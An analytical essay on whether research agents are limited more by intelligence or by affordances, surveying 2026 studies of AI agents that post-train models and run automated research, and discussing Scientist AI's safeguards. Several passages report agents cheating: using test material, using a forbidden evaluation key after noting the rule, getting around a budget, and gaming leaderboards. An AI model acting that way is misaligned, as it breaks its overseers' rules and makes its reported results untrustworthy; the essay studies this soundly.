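A research agent needs several things that its code cannot supply, including permissions and processors. In RSIGym, an agent whose key does not cover the training service cannot use that service to train a model, however good its code is. An efficient program can do more with 16 GPUs than a wasteful one, but it cannot give the agent 10,000.

Data can be just as hard to replace. A study of how people's use of a chatbot changed over a year needs records from that year. An agent could generate artificial conversations, but these would mostly reflect the generating model's predictions of how people behave.

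Some experiments also need people. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, includes questions about whether people can spot a misleading answer or supervise a system that knows more than they do. An agent can simulate the participants, but somebody then has to check that the simulation behaves like real people. Software can also make real participants easier to reach. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI agents that conduct whole studies with human participants, but the participants still have to agree to take part themselves.

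Other alignment questions need very large training runs. A safety method that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one, and a researcher with a few GPUs may have no way to find out. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran into a mild version of this problem when three of its training decisions reversed between two datasets of small photographs.

These cases are enough to reject the strong claim. The weak claim is harder to judge, partly because permissions and skill have no common unit. Researchers can compare the effect of a better model with that of an extra permission, but the result depends on which models and permissions they choose. It also depends on whether more processors count as a "further permission". If they do, the weak claim is doubtful for any research that involves large training runs. The claim is most plausible for small, self-contained experiments such as switching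 off a neuron, where an agent with a shell and the model's weights already has nearly everything it needs.

### Three factors in research output

Dividing research output into three factors makes it easier to see where affordances still matter. They are throughput, the choice of experiment and the amount learned from each experiment. As a rough model,

K = n × v × e

where K is the knowledge gained in a week, n is the number of experiments, v is the average amount that an ideal observer could learn from each one, and e is the share of this that the researcher actually learns. An agent that runs ten experiments a week learns as much as one that runs 20 if its experiments are twice as informative and it interprets them equally well. The model ignores the fact that experiments often overlap or build on each other, but it does show that an agent with no experiments gains no experimental knowledge,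 however well it thinks.

Throughput (n) in machine learning depends mostly on affordances, namely the number of processors, the queue and the budget. Skill also contributes, as when GLM-5.3 replaced a standard training library with its own faster code. In a biology laboratory, n depends on manual labor, equipment and how fast cells grow, and better code would help with only part of this.

The amount learned from each experiment (e) depends mainly on intelligence, since two researchers can draw different conclusions from the same results. It also depends on access to the results. An agent with a model's weights can record every neuron's activity and switch neurons off, while an agent that can only send prompts and read replies can do neither. Greater intelligence would help the second agent interpret the replies, but would not give it access to the neurons.

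Choosing experiments well (v) probably comes closest to pure intelligence. Researchers often call this "taste", and it seems to be specific to a field. An excellent chemist does not automatically know which machine-learning experiments are worth running. AI systems can pick up some taste from papers and other writing, but people usually develop it by running experiments and learning which ones wasted their time. If AI systems learn similarly, an agent that can run more experiments now may choose better ones later.

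In machine learning, affordances can lead to intelligence more directly, because an experiment can produce a more capable model. Training such a model doesn't make the research agent more intelligent, but the agent's developers may use the new model as the next research agent. Permission to train models that could replace the agent therefore deserves separate treatment from permission to run other code, even if the agent uses the same shell for both.

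## What happens when the model or its permissions are varied

If skill matters much more than permissions once a system can run code, a better model should change a research agent's results a great deal, and different permissions should change them only slightly. Several groups published relevant experiments in 2026. Most varied only the model, but Meng and colleagues varied both the model and its permissions in RSIGym, which allows a rough comparison of the two effects.

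### Measuring improvement with the RSI-Index

In RSIGym's main track, six research agents tried to improve the same target system, a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters in a very simple harness. They could change the training data, the training settings and the harness. Each agent did this separately for five benchmarks, with $500 per benchmark for the platform's services. The benchmarks test bug-fixing in real software (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0), competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), and a mix of office, finance and science tasks (SkillsBench).

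The target system started at very different levels on these benchmarks, from 1.65% on SkillsBench to 51.33% on GPQA. Meng and colleagues therefore measure how much of the remaining gap an agent closes. If s₀ is the starting score and s is the final score, both between 0 and 1, this share is

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The RSI-Index is the average share over the five benchmarks. It is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if the target becomes perfect at everything, and negative if the target gets worse overall.

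On AIME, for example, the agent using Claude Opus 5 raised the target's score from 0.3167 (57 correct answers in 180 attempts) to 0.9778 (176 correct). The gain of 0.6611 closed 96.75% of the original gap of 0.6833.

Even the least successful agent closed about 75% of the AIME gap, so a large gain there is less remarkable than it looks. The harnesses agents submitted for AIME also combined several sampled answers to each question, which can raise a score without improving the model at mathematics. AIME accounts for about 40% of Opus 5's index and more than 70% of that of GPT-6 Sol, the lowest-scoring agent.

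"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that continue the work. The main track covers only one step of that process, because the agents improved a separate model and nobody tested whether the improved model could do better research.

### Six agents with the same budget

The table gives each agent's totals for its five runs. The hours include the final evaluation.

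| Research agent | Harness | RSI-Index | Spent, out of $2,500 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0.4809 | $1,910 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 0.4528 | $2,084 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | 0.4343 | $1,096 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 0.4093 | $1,343 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 0.3321 | $862 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 0.2079 | $162 | 16 |

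All six agents improved the target overall, but the highest index was more than twice the lowest. The ranking also varied by benchmark. GPT-6 Sol came last overall but first on SkillsBench, where Opus 5.5 closed only 8% of the gap.

Agents that spent more generally scored higher. The two Opus agents spent the most and scored highest, and the two Sol agents spent the least and scored lowest. The rank correlation across all six agents is about 0.89, although six agents are too few to establish much. Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the ranking, which is right for the top four: Opus 5 spent less than Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek less than Astra, yet each scored higher. Every agent had the same allowance and left some of it unspent, so the differences in spending came from the agents' own choices.

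Those choices varied a lot. The GPT agents typically started training after 11 minutes, compared with 29 for the others, and chose to end their sessions early. GPT-6 Sol submitted its systems for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without completing a test of either during development. Opus 5 spent much longer reading logs. On Terminal-Bench, it found that the target was losing its shell session, stopping when its output was cut off, and repeating itself. It changed the harness to deal with each problem.

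DeepSeek got the best SWE-bench result differently. One of its early checkpoints produced malformed commands, so it trained another on 227 recorded attempts at similar work. This raised the target's score in development from 34.4% to 60.0% with the same harness. Agents that differ in these ways differ in persistence and ability to diagnose faults, as well as in reasoning.

The agents' tools were not quite equal, so some of the gap between the GPT agents and the others may come from the harness. But GPT-6 Sol and Astra both used Codex, and Astra's index was nearly twice Sol's, so the harness cannot explain the whole range.

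### Ten agents in one harness

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in RSI Arena by running all ten agents in one harness they built on Codex's agent loop. They scored each finished model on a scale where 0% is level with the untrained base model and 100% is level with NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant version. Each agent's overall score is the median over 12 benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra led with 76%, followed by MiniMax M3.1 Flash with 57% and GLM-5.3 with 52%. Step 5 Preview came last with 32%. The best agent again achieved more than twice as much as the worst on the same official budget.

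Huang and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. People rated NVIDIA Instruct slightly above Astra's model, at 1,182 points to 1,161. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, so Huang and colleagues calculated ratings that correct for length and formatting. The two models were almost level on these ratings, at 1,094 and 1,095. NVIDIA Instruct answered with its reasoning mode off, which may have made it easier for Astra's model to match.

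The number of GPU-hours an agent used was almost unrelated to its results. The rank correlation was −0.01 with benchmark progress and −0.21 with the corrected human ratings. With ten agents, it would need to be about 0.65 in either direction to stand out from chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, once its model could answer 59 of the 60 questions in a test that Gemini had written. People preferred that model to those of Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. Gemini might still have benefited from more GPU-hours, because its test was evidently too easy to show what was left to improve.

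Even in this experiment, the agents' conditions differed somewhat. Two agents joined about two days late, although they received full budgets. Each agent had $300 for model calls, but Grok 4.7 used it up after 4,255 calls, with 698 GPU-hours still available, while MiniMax needed only $16. Astra and Codex both come from OpenAI, so the harness may have suited the winning agent especially well.

In a second stage, Huang and colleagues gave each agent people's votes on 213 to 276 of its model's conversations, data it could not have produced by writing code. Each agent also got three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150. Eight of the ten then narrowed the gap between their model and NVIDIA Instruct in the corrected human ratings. DeepSeek's model gained the most, as its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Benchmark progress changed by a median of only two percentage points, though Astra's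 rose to 87%.

The votes probably helped, but their effect is uncertain because no group of agents received the extra time without the votes. The agents' instructions also didn't mention safety, and the results were uneven. On a test of harmful assistance, where a higher score means more harmful help, MiniMax's model scored 2.6 after the first stage and 24.5 after the second.

### How much depends on the harness and the time

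*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much a harness can matter. Each agent had to train a small base model for a single named benchmark within ten hours, with one H100 GPU and internet access but no starter code. The full test covers seven benchmarks and four base models.

The best agent in the March 2026 results was Claude Opus 4.6, with an average score of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the developers' own assistant versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to follow the required answer format, because the untrained models reached 18.1% when shown a few worked examples. The agents did better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a function-calling benchmark, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%, though Google was training a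 general assistant and the agent was training only for that benchmark.

Rank and colleagues compared different models in the same harness, and the same model in different harnesses. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%, a difference of 9.7 points. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, a difference of 12 points. Both harnesses let the model run arbitrary commands on the same kind of machine. Changing the harness can therefore affect results as much as changing the model, even when the available actions are nominally almost the same. It doesn't always have this effect, as Opus 4.5 scored about the same in OpenCode as in Claude Code.

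Later work also suggests that the harness affects results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that improved PostTrainBench results by giving the agent's work more structure. One of them, AutoTrainess, provides explicit procedures for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same benchmark, but it too runs them in different harnesses.

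Agents given the same time limit also worked for different lengths of time. Many of the agents in PostTrainBench stopped well before the ten hours were up, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two or three. When Rank and colleagues varied the limit, agents reached about 10–12% in one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

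Some agents cheated. An automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs, more than any other agent, and the flagged runs received the untrained model's score. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use the evaluation's access key to generate training data, then used it that way several hours later. Only a sentence in the instructions prohibited this use, and the key still worked.

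### A training program that runs 52 times as fast

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports a much larger difference between models on a narrower task. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

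This is an example of intelligence increasing throughput (n in the rough model of research output). If each run is 52 times faster, an agent can do 52 runs on the same processor in the time it previously needed for one. But Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was and should not be read as a real-world training speedup. The speedup would be much smaller for code that engineers had already spent months optimizing.

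Anthropic describes the comparison between models as like for like, but it gives the time taken only for the human. It does not say how much time or computing each model could use, or whether the harness stayed the same. The task and checks were constant, so the increase from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that the newer system was better at this work, though it is less clear how much of the increase came from the model alone.

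### One agent with different permissions

To study permissions, Meng and colleagues kept Opus 5 as the research agent and restricted what it could change. Here are the results as changes in the number of successful attempts:

| What Opus 5 could change | Target model | SWE-bench (300 attempts) | Terminal-Bench (267 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, training settings and harness | Qwen3.5 base | +98 | +44 |
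| Data only | Qwen3.5 base | +6 | −5 |
| Data only, without internet | Qwen3.5 base | not run | −7 |
| Harness only | Qwen3.6 Instruct | +50 | +32 |

When Opus 5 could change only the data, it achieved almost nothing. Changes of five or six attempts could easily be due to chance. The model was still highly capable and could write and run code, but the environment fixed the training settings and the harness, so improvements to either were outside the possible outcomes, O(E).

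On SWE-bench, Opus 5 with data-only permissions produced a system that succeeded in 59 attempts, the same number that GPT-6 Sol, the weakest of the six agents, reached with full permissions. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 reached 23 with data-only permissions and GPT-6 Sol reached 47 with full permissions. The restriction brought the best agent down to the level of the worst on one benchmark and well below it on the other. This counts against the weak claim that further permissions add little once a system can run code.

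All six agents are recent frontier models, and the comparison would look different with a wider range. A much less capable agent might gain nothing from full permissions. Meng and colleagues ran a test close to this, asking the smaller Qwen3.8-27B to improve itself on SkillsBench. It chose a version that raised its score on six tasks from 0.58 to 0.75, but its score on all 37 tasks fell slightly, from 0.5666 to 0.5626. That run used a different target and harness, so its results can't be compared directly with the others.

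The run without internet access also failed to beat its starting point, with 21 successes compared with 28. The data-only run with internet access reached only 23, and a difference of two attempts is too small to show much about the effect of internet access. A more useful experiment would remove internet access in the main track, where Opus 5 improved substantially, and measure how much of that improvement remained.

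The offline run helps explain why data alone was not enough. Opus 5 collected about 2,600 examples and trained nine checkpoints. In most of them, it had mixed the target's reasoning into its final answers, which taught the target not to reason. It eventually found the mistake and trained another checkpoint on the base model's own work, with the reasoning kept separate, which recovered roughly the original performance. Meng and colleagues suggest that, with a fixed training recipe, the agent could do little more than reproduce what the base model already did.

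Changing only the harness was much more successful, but those runs started with a different model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they can't show how much of the 98-attempt gain in the main track came from the harness. A smaller comparison within the main track avoids this problem. With the base model's weights unchanged, Opus 5's harness raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved in a development test from 6 to 10 out of 30.

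In another run, Opus 5 improved an existing harness from DeepSeek without changing the target model. It made the harness continue after a cut-off reply, leave necessary background programs running, and check the work before finishing. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 30.34% to 40.82%, mostly after the first rewrite. Training was less dependable. In eight of ten small comparisons from the main track, the more heavily trained version did worse.

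Meng and colleagues doubled the budget to $1,000 for Opus 5 and Astra on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which made less difference than might be expected. Three of the four scores rose, but Astra succeeded on only seven more attempts on SWE-bench and five more on Terminal-Bench. Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 on Terminal-Bench and had 16 fewer successes. None of the four runs spent its full budget. Raising a limit that an agent does not reach can change its plans, but it does not remove an obstacle.

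These comparisons have serious limits. Each configuration had only one run, so an unlucky run could look like the effect of a permission. The agents could also test their systems during development on the same tasks that determined the final score. They were not allowed to train on those tasks, and all the reported submissions passed audits for such training. Meng and colleagues had already stopped and excluded one run in which Opus 5 found a way around its budget. Even without training on the scored tasks, an agent that can change the harness has more ways to fit its system to them than an agent that can change only the data, so the results may exaggerate how much the extra permissions would help on new tasks.

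### All the engineering, but no publishable paper

The data-only runs show a capable agent limited by its permissions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the opposite case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and had an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 write its own paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data.

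Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU credit, its own virtual machine and full internet access. The agents completed all the engineering, although people had to fix one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

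The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but that the agents had tested them badly. Both agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not exist. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

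An AI reviewer within the harness also rejected every draft and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, even though they had the time and tools to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They could run plenty of experiments, but they chose them poorly and drew conclusions that the results did not support.

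When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent had similar problems, but this time it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. The budget did limit this run, but largely because the agent had planned its spending badly.

Greater reasoning effort improved the results, though not enough for either paper to be accepted. In earlier trials on the same two questions, Opus 4.8 ran without its reasoning mode and produced much worse literature reviews and writing. The agent's access was similar in both sets of trials, so this is fairly direct evidence that the improvement came from better thinking.

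Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches, with far more GPU time than the agents had. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design. The task also required a paper, so an agent that found nothing could not report this and stop. Even so, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and more processors would not have fixed either.

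Anthropic reports some progress in research judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to take an unhelpful detour, and asked different models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

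### The same model with a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, with much better results. Their agents tried to train ten faults out of small language models. These included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each training method could use only one H200 GPU for about 30 minutes. Five agents worked on the same fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a leaderboard.

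Unlike the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, these agents had a numerical score to improve. For each fault, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks and calculated the share of the gap closed on each, much as in the RSI-Index. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If an agent closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 0% on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on another, as GPT-6 Sol partly did with AIME.

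For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all of the faults in simulated conversations, which the agents had not optimized for. Agents that worked with only one benchmark did not find methods that generalized in this way, so it was important that people had chosen several varied benchmarks.

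For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agent took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agent's score is also the highest of about 150 methods, so it is probably somewhat too high.

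The human comparison reflects differences in affordances as much as differences in intelligence. The agents could test an idea, learn from the result and try again, while the researchers had to submit a method without running it. People with the same GPU and 48 hours might have done much better. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started new agent runs from the human ideas and found no improvement over runs where the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that human guidance adds little when the problem already has a good scoring metric, although people had chosen both the problem and the metric.

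Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs because the agents had cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or by building training data to imitate a benchmark.

Having a score probably explains much of why Opus 4.8 succeeded in this study but failed to produce a good paper for Kirgis and colleagues. The agents in this study also began each attempt in a fresh session with notes from earlier ones, which may have helped them avoid forgetting instructions or sticking with a failing idea. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which more accurately describes what the agents could do.

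In its summary of the work, Anthropic cautions that the simulated conversations are only a proxy for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Less well-understood problems may have no adequate score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is true of important parts of alignment research, and that automated work on them could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. An agent with more processors could run more experiments on such a problem, but would have no reliable way to tell which results were right.

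## Research loops in which the AI proposes and a fixed program executes

The research agents described so far mostly choose and start their own experiments. A developer could split these jobs so that the AI only proposes experiments and a person or a separate program runs them. Bengio and colleagues planned their non-agentic alternative, Scientist AI, around this split.

### The Scientist AI research cycle

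In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a system that tries to explain the world without acting in it. A world model generates theories that might account for the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system does not settle on one favourite theory. It keeps a probability distribution over many of them, following Bayes' rule:

P(t | D) ∝ P(t) × P(D | t)

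Here t is a theory and D is the data. The last term measures how well the theory predicts the data. The prior, P(t), is higher for theories with shorter descriptions. Each extra bit of description halves the prior, so a theory that needs ten more bits starts out 1,024 times less probable.

The system works out which theories fit the data and proposes experiments that should help to tell them apart. People perform or simulate those experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared the system to a theoretical scientist, who tries to understand experimental data without planning any experiments. He treated planning experiments as a later use of the system's predictions.

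An experiment is worth proposing if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. The 2025 paper avoids equations, but the standard measure of this is the mutual information between the theory and the result:

I(T; Y | e, D) = Σₜ Σᵧ P(t | D) P(y | t, e) log₂ [ P(y | t, e) / P(y | e, D) ]

T is the unknown correct theory, e is the experiment, Y is its result, and y is one possible value of that result. P(y | e, D) is the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. The quantity is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. For a single experiment, it is v in the rough model of research output.

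### Two theories and two experiments

Suppose a language model has started to flatter its users. Theory A is that a particular set of training data caused this, theory B is that something else did, and the two are equally likely. A researcher could retrain the model without that data, which would take 10 GPU-hours. Retraining has a 0.9 chance of removing the flattery if theory A is true and a 0.1 chance if theory B is true. Success would raise the probability of theory A from 50% to 90%, and failure would lower it to 10%. Either result would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the experiment yields about 0.53 bits of information.

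The researcher could also try the same change on a tiny model, using 0.1 GPU-hours. This test is much less conclusive, with predicted success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and yields only about 0.03 bits. But it yields about 0.29 bits per GPU-hour, compared with 0.05 for the larger experiment. The formula doesn't account for compute use, so a developer who wants the system to use less compute has to add it.

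Each repeat of the small experiment yields less information, since there is only one bit to learn. A hundred small runs would use as much compute as the single large run and yield about 0.92 bits in total, which is still clearly better. But this assumes that each run is independent evidence. If the tiny model responds to the data differently from the large one, all hundred runs may be wrong in the same way.

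Real problems have too many theories and possible results to sum over. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to estimate the information gain from synthetic examples. For each example, the system samples an experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory predicts, and calculates the logarithm in the formula. In the case above, a success under theory A gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, and a failure gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. Successes are nine times as common as failures under theory A, so the average is 0.53, and theory B gives the same figure. A network trained on enough of these examples learns to predict the average without anyone running an experiment.

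A second network, the experiment generator, learns to propose experiments through a method called GFlowNet. It is more likely to sample experiments with higher estimated information gain, but it still samples others, which keeps some variety in the proposals. If the probability were strictly proportional to the estimated gain, it would propose the larger experiment about 95% of the time and the smaller one about 5%.

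An informative experiment can also be dangerous or unethical, and the formula does not penalize either. The paper therefore also uses Scientist AI as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

### Replacing the people who run the experiments

In a chemistry laboratory, automating the human part of this cycle would require robots. In machine learning, it requires roughly this:

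```
while budget > 0:
    experiment = generator.sample(data)
    result = executor.run(experiment)
    data.append((experiment, result))
    budget -= experiment.cost
```

The executor is ordinary software that runs the program the AI proposes and returns its output. It saves people little work, since a person performing a machine-learning experiment mostly just starts a program. But that person could have refused to start it, and replacing them with software removes some of the safeguards in the original design.

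Statelessness is the first to weaken. Bengio and colleagues want every query to go to a fresh copy of the system, with no memory of earlier queries, because persistent memory could help a hidden goal to develop. They say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent, which is "precisely what we aim to avoid". The five lines above do this. Each call to the model still starts with no memory, but it reads a data file that records every earlier experiment.

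In his talk, Bengio treats agency as a matter of degree and measures it roughly by how unlikely the same success would be with random choices. If only one move in a hundred is good at each of a hundred turns in a game of Go, a random player has a chance of about 10⁻²⁰⁰ of choosing a good move every time, which corresponds to more than 660 bits. A research loop that reliably reached a difficult result through a hundred similar choices would score just as high, even if no single call to the model involved planning beyond the next experiment.

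The rule against feedback from the real world still holds in part. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest statement of it, and comes from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to develop Scientist AI. The paper requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours a version of the predictor because of what its predictions bring about. If people later observe those consequences, they can add them to a larger data set for a future training run, but the current run never uses them.

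An automatic loop could follow this rule and still retrain the predictor every night. Each run would reward only accuracy on a fixed set of data, but a growing share of that data would come from experiments chosen by earlier versions. In reply to a related worry, Bengio and colleagues argue that the current training run does not reward the predictor for manipulating future data, which seems right for a single run. The developer would break the rule by keeping whichever version had proposed the most successful experiments, which would be natural in a laboratory that wanted results.

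Automation would also let an executor's results enter the data as facts without anyone looking at them. The 2026 design separates facts from claims, so it records a sentence in a scientific article as "someone wrote X" and not as "X is true", but it counts direct measurements and executed computations as facts. Step 5 Preview's crashed jobs in RSI Arena, for example, would have gone into the data as completed training runs.

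The loop best preserves the AI's lack of a preferred outcome. In the example of the flattering model, success and failure are equally informative, so the generator has no reason to favor either. It does favor experiments that reduce uncertainty, which is a weak kind of goal, and the 2025 paper warns that a system might tamper with its sources of information to achieve it. The proposed remedy is to exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and to treat the AI's computation as outside the hypothetical world it reasons about. If a developer replaced information gain with a benchmark score, the loop would favor high scores.

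Bengio and colleagues accept that, within their own design, reinforcement learning could in principle tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, because its environment would be static and confined to the computer. This argument is reasonable for a program that picks learning rates from a range of numbers, but less reassuring for one that can submit any code to a shared cluster, where other people's jobs and files keep changing. The trained model may also be used outside the computer when the research is finished.

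### Program search with a fixed evaluator

Many existing systems fall between Scientist AI and a free-running research agent. In a program-search system, a language model writes a candidate program, and a separate evaluator runs and scores it. A fixed search algorithm then chooses which earlier candidates the model sees before writing the next one. The best-known example, AlphaEvolve, improved on the previous best results for about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems.

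The model in such a system can take very few actions directly. It cannot open a file, check a queue or test an idea before proposing it, and it is given only what the search algorithm puts in its prompt. However, the evaluator runs whatever program the model writes, so the possible outcomes depend on what that program can access. The loop also has a definite goal, because the algorithm always selects for higher scores, whether or not the model has that goal.

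*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) applies this method to machine learning. Its executor turned language models' ideas into code and ran the code in parallel on GPUs. Within ten rounds of search, the system raised the score on a post-training task from 48.0% to 69.4%. On a pre-training task, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The paper also tested using reinforcement learning to train the model on its experimental results, but this led to mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing much the same ideas.

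*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an executor for the same two kinds of task. The executor receives an idea in ordinary language, writes the code, runs the experiment and returns a score. Turning a loose idea into working code takes considerable skill, so this executor does more than the one in the five-line loop. The validation code is in a separate file that the executor can't read or change, to prevent cheating.

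Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave their agents more freedom but kept the evaluator outside their control. Each agent received a record of earlier experiments, edited the training code and submitted it. Outside software measured the result, and people did not intervene during the search. In one task, the agents raised a small language model's score on CORE, a collection of language tests, from 0.1618 to 0.2244 over 200 trials. In an important step, one agent replaced a slow part of the attention code, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text.

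Ning and colleagues also measured how much the record of earlier results helped. In another task, agents that shared the record reduced the model's error by 0.73% in 200 trials, with 16 successive improvements, compared with 0.33% and three improvements without it. These were single runs, so the exact figures may not replicate, but it is unsurprising that the record helped. The result suggests that a laboratory that kept its research system stateless for safety would lose much of its progress.

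A fixed evaluator can accept a program that scores well without solving the intended problem. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) found that several evaluators from earlier work did this. On a signal-processing task, their system scored 0.93 under the original evaluator and 0.79 under a corrected one.

### Letting the proposer run its own experiments

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a program-search system gains when its model can test ideas before submitting them. It compared two versions of one agent, both of which remembered their earlier work and could edit a program and submit it to a hidden evaluator. The only difference was that one version could also write and run up to ten experiments of its own before each submission.

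In one task, the program had to pack items into as few bins as possible, seeing one item at a time. The table gives the percentage by which the final programs exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins, and the cost of the model calls. Each figure is an average of five runs. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, gets each program from the model in a single request.

| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash |
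|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own experiments | 3.4%, $1.08 | 4.5%, $4.48 | 3.7%, $3.69 |
| Same agent without them | 5.5%, $0.42 | 6.3%, $0.56 | 6.0%, $0.34 |
| OpenEvolve | 5.7%, $3.06 | 5.5%, $0.69 | 6.1%, $1.10 |

Permission to experiment improved the result with all three models. Without it, the agent did about as well as OpenEvolve, so memory and control over its own editing were evidently not enough to outperform it. This is cleaner evidence for the value of a permission than the single runs in RSIGym, because Peng and colleagues kept the model, task and submission limit the same and repeated each run. The result counts against the weak form of the collapse argument in one respect, but the permission was largely to run code, which that argument already treats as special.

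Across this task and a second one, scheduling factory jobs, the experimenting agent reached OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 formal evaluations in five of six cases, while OpenEvolve had 180. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's efficiency because it excludes the agent's own tests, up to ten per submission.

Whether the agent or OpenEvolve was cheaper depended on the model. The agent was cheaper with DeepSeek, which averaged 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request when it had to reason without running code, compared with about 1,000 when it could experiment. With the other two models, the agent was more expensive, mostly because every request resent the growing conversation. At equal cost, GLM did about as well on bin packing with either method.

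Another of their experiments shows why testing first can save so many submissions. Agents had to recover a formula for population growth that included a regular cycle, but the evaluator's fitting routine kept settling on the wrong frequency. Agents with permission to experiment scanned possible frequencies themselves, and two of the three parallel searches found the correct formula on their first submission. Without that permission, agents could test ideas only by submitting them to the evaluator, and the first to succeed needed 107 submissions.

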